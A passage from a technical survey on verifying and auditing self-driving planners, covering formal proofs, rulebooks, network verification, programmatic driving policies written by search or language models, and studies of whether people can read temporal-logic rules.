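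Later work replaced the paper proof with one checked by computer. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that the RSS rules were not written in a formal logic, so nobody could systematically derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which software controls continuous motion. The paper proved that the model rules out collisions along the lane and translated it into Python by steps that preserve the proof. This prevents the kind of mismatch between paper and program that hid PDM-Closed's replanning fault, but only for speed and distance, not for steering.

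### Ranking rules that conflict

RSS covers safety, but a car must also obey traffic rules, and sometimes it cannot obey all of them. Suppose a parked van partly blocks a lane whose centre line is solid. The car can cross the line, squeeze past the van or stay where it is. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with priorities. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less.

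The table applies this to the van, with invented numbers.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the van | Shortfall from 1 m clearance | Time over the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | yes | 0 m | 0 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | no | 0.6 m | 0 s |
| Cross the line | no | 0 m | 4 s |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest, so stopping is the worst choice. The car crosses the solid line if the clearance rule ranks above the solid-line rule, and squeezes past with 0.4 m to spare if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues saw the same change in their planner when they swapped these two priorities in a scenario with a stationary vehicle ahead. If the designer leaves the two rules unranked, the rulebook permits either manoeuvre.

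If there is also an oncoming car and a top-ranked rule against collisions, crossing the line is no longer acceptable. Under either order, the car then squeezes past the van instead of waiting, because the rule against being blocked ranks above the rule against poor clearance. A reader can find this flaw from the order of the rules alone. The planner can choose the sensible trajectory, waiting 7 seconds and then crossing, only if it looks far enough ahead to consider it. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a car overtaking a long truck complies with every rule until it nears a traffic sign and no longer has room to finish the manoeuvre or return to its lane.

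Under PDM-Closed's score, a new proposal could reverse the ranking of two others. A rulebook avoids this problem because it compares two trajectories only by their own violations. Censi and colleagues also proved that an engineer can rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any existing preference. Adding a rule anywhere else may reverse one. Guarantees about the side effects of changing a planner are rare, and this one covers the ranking of trajectories but not the search that generates them.

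The priorities still need a justification. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and the team estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top but considered the order of the other rule groups open to debate. They wanted public regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. A single fixed order may not be enough. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark built on rulebooks, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road. Planners also have to rank trajectories whose outcomes they can only forecast, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to such cases.

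Many projects that translate traffic law into formulas use temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "until". *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites formalised rules for interstates from 2020 and for intersections from 2022. Experiments have also tested whether people understand such formulas. The rules can carry over between countries. For the 34 traffic signs that Smirnova and colleagues formalised from Russian law, they found equivalents for 84 percent in France, 91 percent in China and 97 percent in the United Kingdom. However, they left out signs whose meaning depends on the time of day or the type of vehicle, which are harder to formalise.

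A listed rule may not check anything. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) publishes a catalogue of 25 rules with their thresholds. The entries for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no trajectory can violate, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded human drive, which is not a legal requirement. Because the catalogue is published, an auditor can discount a result such as "no violations of the turn-signal rule", which would be misleading on its own.

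### Replacing a network with a tree

A rulebook defines good driving but doesn't prove that any planner achieves it. One way to get such a proof for a trained policy is to replace the network with something easier to analyse. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with a method called VIPER, which produces a decision tree. The tree chooses an action by following a branching series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities, such as "is the ball more than 3 units to the left?"

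1. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network until it performs the task well.
2. The network acts in the simulator, and VIPER records each state together with the action the network chose.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records.
4. The tree acts in the simulator. VIPER records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree.
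5. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited, much as Waymo's imitation policy drifted away from its recordings. VIPER also keeps the tree small by giving more weight to states where a wrong action has serious consequences. Its tree needed 769 nodes to play the Atari game Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 for a tree trained without the weighting.

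Decision trees are easy to verify because each path through a tree's questions defines a simple region of states where the action is always the same. If the motion within each region follows linear equations, the statement "the player loses" can be written as a combination of linear inequalities. A program called a solver can then either find values that satisfy them, which provide a counterexample, or prove that none exist.

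Bastani and colleagues applied this to a simplified Pong game in which a paddle must keep a ball in play. Their 31-node tree scored perfectly in tests, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and missed the ball. The original network did not have this flaw, so the conversion had introduced it. The team added one question at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved in under 5 seconds that the corrected tree never loses. They also proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, but only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

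These tasks are far simpler than road driving. The simplified Pong game has a state of five numbers, exactly known physics and no opponent. PDM-Closed accounts for up to 135 nearby objects, many of them controlled by people whose reactions no equation describes. Even for the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the dynamics and could not prove that the tree never loses. They proved only how far the inputs could shift around five game states without changing the tree's action.

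Even when a computer can verify a tree, the tree may be too large for a person to predict its decisions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, arguing that nobody can work through a deep tree by hand.

### Proofs about the network itself

In 2018, verifying a tree was much faster than verifying a network. Verifying the tree took under 3 seconds at each of the five Atari states. Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on a comparable network at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth. Network verifiers have since improved. Many now use bound propagation, which takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. If that range lies within the safe limits, the property holds for every input. The calculated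 range can be wider than the true one, so a failed attempt does not prove the network unsafe. The verifier can split the inputs into smaller ranges and try again.

The field's annual competition for these tools has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up in two months with an AI coding assistant. The test networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and a new set of problems concerned adaptive cruise control.

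Comparing the upper figure with the 68 million weights of KE:SAI's driving policy is misleading, because the 138-million-parameter network classifies images. A typical question about such a network is whether its answer for one picture stays the same when the pixels change slightly, whereas a driving property has to hold across all scenes and over time. The networks for control tasks were much smaller, and a well-known one for avoiding aircraft collisions has 13,000 parameters and five inputs.

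Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, split the proof in two to cover trips of any length. They first proved that a car in a single lane never hits the car ahead as long as every acceleration it chooses meets a written condition similar to RSS. They then trained a network that received the positions and speeds of up to five cars and chose whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate. A verifier searched all the states covered by the proof for any in which the network's choice broke the condition.

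The search took 3.6 hours, and the network failed. Prebet and colleagues counted 538 crashes in the simulator's default settings, including one that braking would have prevented. Had the network passed, the guarantee would have covered driving of any duration, even though nobody can read the controller. A planner can therefore be checked against a written property even if the planner itself isn't written as rules. The same property can also be used to block a network's actions while it drives, as in some hybrid planners.

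They also found that the simulator did not match the written specification, in which "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's original set-up, the command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car. The team had to train a new network with direct control of braking before the verification made sense.

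The networks in that study worked from positions and speeds. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verified small end-to-end networks that turned a camera image into a steering angle. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons and drove in a simulator at a constant 20 miles per hour. For points along two routes, the team rendered the same view in clear weather, in fog, at night and in low sun. They blended the clear image with each of the others, in proportions from 0 (clear) to 1 (for example, full fog), and calculated how far the steering could drift at any blend. They set the limit on this drift at the average steering error that would take the car out of its lane within 1.85 seconds, a time they had fitted to earlier drives.

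On the highway route, the verifier's results matched the simulated drives in all six cases with degraded visibility. On an urban route, it found a weakness that a check at full strength would have missed. One network's average error was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit at a setting of 0.41. In low sun, the error rose from 0.37 of the limit at full strength to 1.87 times the limit at a setting of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues say this explains why the network left its lane on every simulated lap in low sun. But those laps were at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so something else must have contributed. The team has not yet run simulated drives at the intermediate settings, and an even blend of two pictures may not look like thin fog.

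These results cover steering alone, or speed control in one lane. Ghalan and colleagues kept their networks small because verification gets harder as networks grow, and even the compressed, in-car version of Alpamayo 2 Super is far larger. Written rules have the advantage here, because the RSS proof takes about a page and holds for any speeds. But none of these projects proved anything about a complete rule-based planner such as PDM-Closed, which also searches over proposals and forecasts what other road users will do. A proof about one rule therefore should not be compared with the failure to verify a whole driving network.

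### Wrong inputs, missing properties and over-caution

A proof about written rules assumes that the planner's inputs are correct. In the RSS example, the safe gap is 54 m when the front car travels at 15 m/s. If perception reports 15 m/s but the true speed is 10 m/s, the safe gap is 62 m, and a car that keeps to 54 m has lost its guarantee without breaking any rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that engineers can validate sensing separately on recorded data, and that independent sensor systems are very unlikely to err at the same time. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough, but this depends on the sensors failing independently, which is doubtful in heavy fog or spray. The end-to-end proof by Ghalan and colleagues covers every step from image to steering, so it does not have to assume that a separate perception system is correct, but it holds only for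 the images in the chosen set.

Proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. In earlier verification competitions, the organisers tolerated small numerical errors in counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule in 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the computer runs the network.

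A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. A car that never moves satisfies the theorem about following distance, because it will never hit the car ahead. The theorem also doesn't cover stop signs. Engineers can add more properties and use rulebooks to organise them. A proof saves them from having to imagine every scenario, but they still have to think of each kind of failure they want to rule out.

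Guarantees can also make a car drive too cautiously. At 20 m/s, a gap of 74 m takes 3.7 seconds to cover, and other drivers may keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a serious objection, because a car that blocks traffic is of little use. Their formula gives the smallest gap that is safe under its assumptions, so any excess caution comes from the constants. For automated cars, they suggest constants that assume a shorter response time and stronger braking than for human drivers.

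Network verification can also be too strict. On the urban route, Ghalan and colleagues' verifier did not certify one network for fog or night driving, although the network had stayed in its lane on every lap in both conditions. The verifier let the strength of the fog or darkness vary independently at each of 133 points along the road, which real fog does not do, and found combinations that pushed the steering about 20 percent past the limit.

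## Experiments with driving policies written as programs

Engineers wrote PDM-Closed and the rulebooks by hand, and someone has to extend them to cover each new situation. Several research groups have instead generated the whole policy automatically as a short program, either by searching possible programs or by asking a language model to write one. Ideally, such a program would improve with training and an auditor could still read it. The experiments measure how well these programs drive but provide very little evidence on whether people can read them.

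### A racing controller found by search

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that steer and accelerate a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The car drives alone on the track and has 29 sensors.

The team's DSL contains little more than numbers, arithmetic and the functions `peek` and `fold`. `peek` returns a sensor's reading at a given time step, and `fold` here adds up the last five readings. A "sketch" fixes the general shape of the program. For TORCS, the sketch allows only PID controllers and if-statements that switch between them. A PID controller is a standard formula that adds the current distance from a target value, the sum of recent distances, and the latest change. The search has to find the sensors, conditions and constants.

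For acceleration on the Aalborg track, it found this program, shown here in simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:   target = 0.44
otherwise:                            target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  × (target − rpm)
             + 0.01  × (sum of target − rpm over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

The engine speed, rpm, runs from 0 to 1. Track position runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, so on a track 10 metres wide, the program's first line applies only in a strip 1 centimetre across. The car is almost never in that strip, so the second line applies nearly all the time, even though the program looks like a rule for running the engine faster in the middle of the track. When the team banned if-statements, the lap time at Aalborg rose only from 158.9 to 165.1 seconds. On an easier track, CG-Speedway-1, where the strip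 is ten times narrower, it rose from 61.56 to 61.60 seconds.

The target of 0.40 is also easy to misread, because the program does not always accelerate the car when the engine speed is below it. If the engine speed is 0.38 and has been rising by 0.01 per time step, the three terms are about 0.08, 0.002 and −0.49, so the command is negative and the car does not accelerate. The program reacts mostly to changes in engine speed because the third constant is large. Anyone can work this out from the text, but they have to do the arithmetic.

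Gradient descent cannot find such a program directly, because swapping one sensor for another or adding an if-statement is a discrete change. Searching for the highest reward is also difficult, because small edits can change the reward erratically. The team's method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), therefore makes the program imitate a trained network, much as VIPER fits a decision tree to one. NDPS lists program templates similar to the current program, shorter ones first, and fits their constants so that the outputs match the network's recorded actions as closely as possible. It keeps the best match, lets that program drive a lap, and records the situations the program reached and what the network would have done in each. The cycle repeats until the reward stops improving.

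Without the network, the search found a program that took 127 seconds per lap on CG-Speedway-1, but within the 12-hour limit it found none that could finish a race at Aalborg. Without the records from the program's own laps, it found no working program for either track. It also failed on both tracks without the sketch, so the method depends heavily on an engineer who already knows what a good racing controller looks like.

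The finished programs were slower than the networks they imitated, by 13 percent on CG-Speedway-1 and 45 percent at Aalborg. But they steered much more smoothly and finished races on all four tracks that they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all four. They also coped better with faulty sensors. When the simulator blocked readings from the engine-speed and track-position sensors half the time, the program drove 1,477 metres at Aalborg before crashing, and the network drove 71 metres. The team chose to test these two sensors because they could see from the program's text that it relied on them.

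The team also proved that the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 as long as the engine speed is nearly steady. They proved that the command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03 too, but this was of little use because the simulator already limits the command. Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and offered the printed programs as evidence of readability.

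### Improving the program and the network together

A program that imitates a network can reproduce its failures. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) repeated the training 25 times on each of five tracks. On the Aalborg track, 40 percent of the networks crashed, and so did 40 percent of the NDPS programs that imitated them. On the Alpine 2 track, 92 percent of both crashed.

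Their alternative, PROPEL, starts from a simple hand-written controller and adds a small correction from a neural network:

combined action = program's action + λ × network's action

Here λ is a small constant. Gradient descent improves the network while the program stays fixed. A search like the one in NDPS then finds a new program that imitates the combination, and the cycle repeats. The network never moves far from what a program can express, so less is lost in each conversion.

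Verma and colleagues also proved a bound on how far PROPEL's programs fall short of the best one in the language. Averaged over T rounds, the shortfall is at most of the order of σ·√(1/T + ε) + β, where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias, and ε the error in fitting each program. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term, so poorly fitted programs limit the result however long training lasts. The proof assumes that the objective being minimized is a convex function of the policy, which roughly means it has no misleading local optimum, and real driving tasks may not satisfy this assumption.

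In the simulator, PROPEL's programs crashed in 12 percent of runs at Aalborg and 16 percent on Alpine 2, far less often than the networks. Where the networks succeeded, they were faster, with a median lap of 101 seconds at Aalborg against 147 for the programs. Training made PROPEL's car faster but less safe. The hand-written controller it started from, only a few lines long, never crashed on any track but took 403 seconds to lap Alpine 2, compared with 257 after training.

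When the team allowed decision trees instead of PID programs, the median lap at Aalborg fell to 110 seconds, close to the network's time. The trees transferred to new tracks less well than the programs, though better than the networks. The team did not test whether people could read the trees or the programs.

### How much of the transfer comes from driving slowly

Papers on programmatic policies often cite these racing results as evidence that programs cope better than networks with unfamiliar situations. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs did better simply because they drove more slowly, which makes a car more likely to get round an unexpected sharp bend.

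To test this, they trained new networks with a small change to the reward:

reward = β·v·cos θ − |v·sin θ| − v·|d|

The car's speed is v, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original reward uses β = 1 and the cautious version uses β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward is v·(β − |d|). If d is 1 at the edge of the track, the original reward increases with speed anywhere on the track. The cautious reward increases with speed only in the middle half, so a car that drifts wide in bends gets a higher reward by slowing down.

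The table compares lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column shows how many of the cautious networks learned their training track, and how many of those could also drive the new tracks.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
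| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Most of the gap between the program and the networks disappeared when only networks that had learned to drive were counted. The four that learned Aalborg were faster than the program there and still finished on both new tracks. But more than half of the cautious networks never learned their training track, and only a third of those trained on CG-Speedway-1 could drive CG Track 2. The program's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from three training runs, and NDPS crashed often in the larger 2019 experiment.

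PROPEL's results fit the explanation about speed. Programs trained on either of the two easier tracks typically crashed on the three harder ones. Programs trained at Aalborg could complete a lap of an easier track, but took 201 seconds, compared with 94 for a program trained on that track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that racing programs would stop transferring to other tracks if the search found faster programs.

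Researchers found a second confounding factor in a toy world where a robot moves around a grid. In earlier experiments, the programs could use only the cells next to the robot. One of the networks they were compared with received the whole grid, and another had the narrow view but a more complex design that is harder to train. When the researchers gave a simple network the same narrow view plus its own last action, and trained it on grids no larger than 12 by 12, it scored perfectly on 100 by 100 grids in four of five tasks. The programs scored perfectly in only two. A program's short list of inputs helps it ignore irrelevant information, but an engineer can restrict a network's inputs too.

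The result was less clear when the task was to drive out of a parking space. The policies were trained with wide gaps between the neighbouring cars and tested with narrower ones. Networks did far better than programs in training (86 percent success against 26), but in the tests networks succeeded from 18 percent of positions and programs from 16 percent. Two of the 30 programs and none of the 15 networks solved every test position, so the program search occasionally found a general solution.

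Rajabpour and colleagues think that programs would have an advantage in tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which are hard for networks to learn. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall is not enough to reach the goal. A language model wrote a standard queue-based search algorithm that solved mazes of any size, while a network with memory reached the goal about a tenth of the time. The comparison was uneven because the program could look up the whole map and the goal's position before moving. In driving, the closest equivalent is finding a route through a map of lanes, which PDM-Closed already does with a search algorithm. Nothing in the experiment suggests that programs would have a similar advantage in choosing a gap or a speed.

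These results weaken the claim that programs drive more reliably in new places. They do not affect the case for auditing, because an auditor can still see which two sensors the racing program uses. The team considers programs "intuitively" more interpretable but did not test whether they are.

### Driving rules written by a language model

With language models, researchers can now search for programs without a purpose-built DSL or sketch. In *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three copies of o3-mini, each with its own instructions, write a decision tree in Python for driving on a simulated motorway.

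The planner receives a description of the road, the traffic rules and a driving style, and writes tactics in English. Each tactic has a name, a condition for using it, a priority and a procedure. One tactic is to change lanes when the car ahead is too close and the gap is shrinking quickly, preferably to the left, and to slow down if neither lane is safe. The coder turns the tactics into a Python function that controls the car in the simulator. After a collision, the summarizer receives the recent movements of all the vehicles, the tactics and the code. It identifies whether the tactics or the code were at fault and sends advice to the planner or the coder, which then tries again. The final Python function runs without any language model.

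Every second, the function chooses one of five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, move left or move right. Speeds range from 20 to 40 m/s, and the planner's instructions state that braking is impossible, so the car cannot make the emergency stop that PDM-Closed uses as a fallback. These simplifications make the program much easier to write and read than a real planner.

Zeng and colleagues compared ADRD with DiLu, which uses a language model to make every decision, and with a network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average number of seconds each drove safely across 20 random scenarios.

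| Setting | ADRD | DiLu | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (4 lanes) | 25.15 | 23.00 | 10.90 |
| Hard (5 lanes, denser traffic) | 16.75 | 16.00 | 8.60 |
| Extreme (6 lanes, densest traffic) | 13.55 | 10.10 | 5.50 |

The lead over DiLu is small in the first two settings, and the paper does not report how much the times varied between scenarios. ADRD has a clearer advantage in speed, since DiLu needed more than 12 seconds per decision, which is too slow to control a real car.

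The comparison with PPO is weak evidence about trained policies in general. The network trained for 90,000 steps, which is 25 hours of driving at one decision per second. Jaeger and colleagues used 300 million samples for their driving policy, over 3,000 times as many, though in a different simulator. A fair test would have required training the network until it stopped improving.

The programs also became harder to follow as traffic got denser. Zeng and colleagues asked for an aggressive driving style on a four-lane road and measured the resulting trees:

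| Traffic density | Nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 34 |

The number of nodes grew by a third, but the depth more than tripled. Depth matters most to someone trying to predict a decision, because it is the largest number of steps they may have to follow from the top of the tree. Even the densest traffic in this table is lighter than in the normal setting of the driving test, which had a density of 2.00. The paper does not give tree sizes for the harder settings, where the programs may well be even less readable. A cautious style produced a simpler tree than an aggressive one, so some of the complexity comes from driving fast in traffic.

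A more recent system, *REINS* (2026), stores a language model's proposed rules in a memory that never shrinks, so the amount an auditor has to read can only grow.

ADRD's English tactics are easier to read than its code, but the code controls the car. If the coder misinterprets a tactic, the car will not follow the policy that the text describes. The summarizer is instructed to look for such implementation errors. An auditor could use the tactics as a guide to what the code should do, but would still have to check the code. Zeng and colleagues say experts can easily read and modify their trees, but they support this only with drawings of the trees and did not ask any experts to try.

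### Faults that readers can find in generated code

The best evidence that reading a generated driving program can help comes from an older system, *LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 to write policies for the driving simulator CARLA. The program receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and returns a steering angle and one of three speeds: MOVE (6 m/s), SLOW (1 m/s) or STOP.

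LangProp improves programs step by step, much as gradient descent improves weights. It runs a collection of programs on driving data and scores each one by how often it matches an expert's actions. A language model then rewrites some of the best programs, using the cases where they did worst. LangProp keeps the highest-scoring programs for the next round. One complete training run used about 2,800 model responses and cost roughly $150.

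Programs trained only on recorded driving matched the expert well on the recordings but scored 0.07 out of 100 on the training routes, because the car stood still. The team read the code and found the reason in a few lines of one program, which returned a speed of zero whenever the car's current speed was already close to zero. This rule scores well on the recordings because a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next moment. Waymo's researchers had found the same copycat problem in their network.

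Training on the program's own driving, with penalties for collisions and other violations, removed the fault and raised the score on the test routes to 80.9. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with similar access to the simulator's data scored 63.4. But a program the team had written by hand scored 95.2, and its logic for avoiding collisions takes about 100 lines.

Ishida and colleagues also printed one of the successful programs, about 150 lines long. Its rule for slowing down near obstacles can never apply, because the program records the distance to an obstacle only after the obstacle has met the condition for stopping, and it checks the stopping rule first. The car therefore only ever moves at full speed or stops, although someone who skims the code would expect it to slow to 1 m/s as it approaches a hazard.

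The stopping rule also covers more than the "collision course" check described in a code comment. The program adds 2 metres to the width of each vehicle, so for two cars that are each 2 metres wide, the rule applies whenever their centres are within 4 metres of each other sideways. Neighbouring lanes are usually about 3.5 metres apart, so at 6 m/s the program stops for a car in the next lane up to about 25 metres ahead, even if that car is driving away.

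An auditor can establish both faults from the program's text, without running it. But nothing in the training process favored removing the useless rule, because programs are selected by score and a line that never runs doesn't affect the score. The comments and variable names in such a program describe what the language model's code is supposed to do, but the reader still has to check whether it does. The team's discovery of the copycat fault is an example of tracing, but the readers had built the system themselves.

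### Short programs and one-line edits

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to a game in which a spacecraft has to land on the moon. Their best program earned an average reward of 143.6, compared with 214 for a network trained by PPO on about the same amount of simulated experience. The program landed successfully more often, in 70 percent of attempts compared with 60 percent for the network. The team scored each program over ten attempts, and if the success rates are also based on ten attempts, they differ by one landing.

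The program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three phases by altitude. Guo and colleagues use line count to measure interpretability and report that running the evolution longer shortened the code from 80 lines to 59. But their results table gives 30 to 50 lines for programs from shorter runs, so it is unclear whether the code shrank or grew. Line count is also a weak measure, since the racing program has only a handful of lines and its if-statement is still easy to misunderstand. No outside readers took part in this study either.

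Researchers have tested editing these programs mainly in video games. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents INTERPRETER, which converts a trained network into a small decision tree and then into Python. Unlike VIPER's trees, its trees can compare two quantities in one step, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle in Pong, which keeps them small. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games. They could not control two simulated legged robots, which suggests that 64 nodes are too few for some physical tasks.

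In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height, where a person would expect the ball's height. The two are 99.9 percent correlated in normal play, so training did not favor the ball's height. In a modified game where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, the original program's performance dropped. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's prevented the drop and did not affect performance in the normal game. In an earlier study, correcting a network required hiding the opponent and retraining the network.

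The second edit concerned Seaquest, a game in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers but earns points for shooting enemies. The researchers added one line at the top of the program to send the submarine to the surface once it has picked up a diver. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. But a line at the top overrides everything below it, including any rule for dodging enemies on the way up. The obvious fix to the five-line driving program failed for the same reason, so an engineer should test more than the behaviour the edit was meant to improve.

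INTERPRETER is also the only one of these systems whose developers asked other people about readability. They showed 19 machine-learning practitioners four kinds of policy for Pong, and the practitioners rated INTERPRETER's programs the most understandable and trustworthy. These ratings are opinions and don't show whether the participants could correctly predict what a policy would do.

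## Experiments on whether people can read formal rules

People can rate a program as understandable and still misread it, so a better test asks questions with right and wrong answers. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave such a test to 62 adults. The test used signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as position and speed. Robotics papers often call STL rules "human-interpretable".

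### Judging rules for a capture-the-flag game

In the game, blue robots move around a grid and have to bring a flag home while avoiding red robots, which stand still. Each participant saw a map and an STL rule that limits where the blue robots may be and when. They then chose one of three answers: the rule is valid (every plan that obeys it wins the game), no plan can obey it, or some plan obeys it and loses.

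This invented rule is a simple example:

```
F[0,20] (x = 9 and y = 4)   and   G[0,30] not (x = 6 and y = 4)
```

Suppose a rule requires the blue robot to be at the flag (column 9, row 4) at some time between steps 0 and 20, written F[0,20], and to stay off the red robot's square (column 6, row 4) at every time between steps 0 and 30, written G[0,30]. The rule is invalid because the robot can obey it without winning, by reaching the flag and never carrying it home. A reader who pictures one winning plan that obeys the rule, and doesn't check for losing ones, will approve it.

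Participants first practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases each and earned money for every correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right (45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). That is above the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers, but below the average of about 50 percent that someone would have scored by answering "valid" every time, because half of the rules in the study were valid.

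Participants approved rules more often than not, whether the rules were valid or allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all the plans a rule permits. An auditor who did the same would miss failures that the audit is meant to find.

The team showed the rules as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the length or nesting of the rules, although all were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

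Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues with computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software. When a formula referred to real-world things, these readers used everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic. A familiar name such as "gap" can likewise lead readers to assume they know what a driving rule does. This complicates the first premise of the argument for written driving logic, that its quantities have names people already use.

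Thirteen participants described themselves as familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. Greater familiarity went with somewhat higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the familiar group was very confident, and equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so a regulator could not use an expert's confidence to judge whether the expert had read a rule correctly.

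The study did not compare rules with a neural network, so it cannot show that rules are as hard to read as trained policies. People might do far worse with a list of weights. The study also had no driving task, and participants had no simulator, solver or other debugging tool. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to checking real robots.

The task was also demanding, because an STL rule permits many plans and the reader has to consider all of them. IDM, by contrast, calculates one acceleration from one set of inputs. The results therefore apply most directly to checking traffic rules written in temporal logic, and provide little evidence about how well people can trace a single decision.

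### Drawing examples before answering

Siu and four colleagues at the same laboratory then tried to help readers by making them work through examples (Hurley, Paleja et al., 2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*). They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. The rules were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, but used the words "always" and "eventually" instead of letters. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

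One group only read the rules. A second group had to draw three winning paths before approving a rule, or one losing path before rejecting it. A third group did the same using software that blocked any path that broke the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with automatic checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

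The differences in accuracy were not significant, even though drawing paths took nearly twice as long as reading alone. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who gave up on the task, so the average for all participants was probably lower. This time, participants were not significantly better at judging valid rules than invalid ones, so the tendency to approve may depend on how researchers pose the question.

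The paths help explain why drawing them did not improve the answers. In the group without automatic checks, 34 percent of the paths broke the rule, so some participants had misread it. But when a rule was invalid, wrong answers were accompanied by paths that obeyed it more often than right answers were. These participants understood the rule well enough to draw paths it permits, but they missed the path that loses, and examples of success cannot establish that a rule always works.

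One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A solver searches for such edge cases automatically, as in Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show them to readers, but did not test this.

### How "until" and "always" mislead readers

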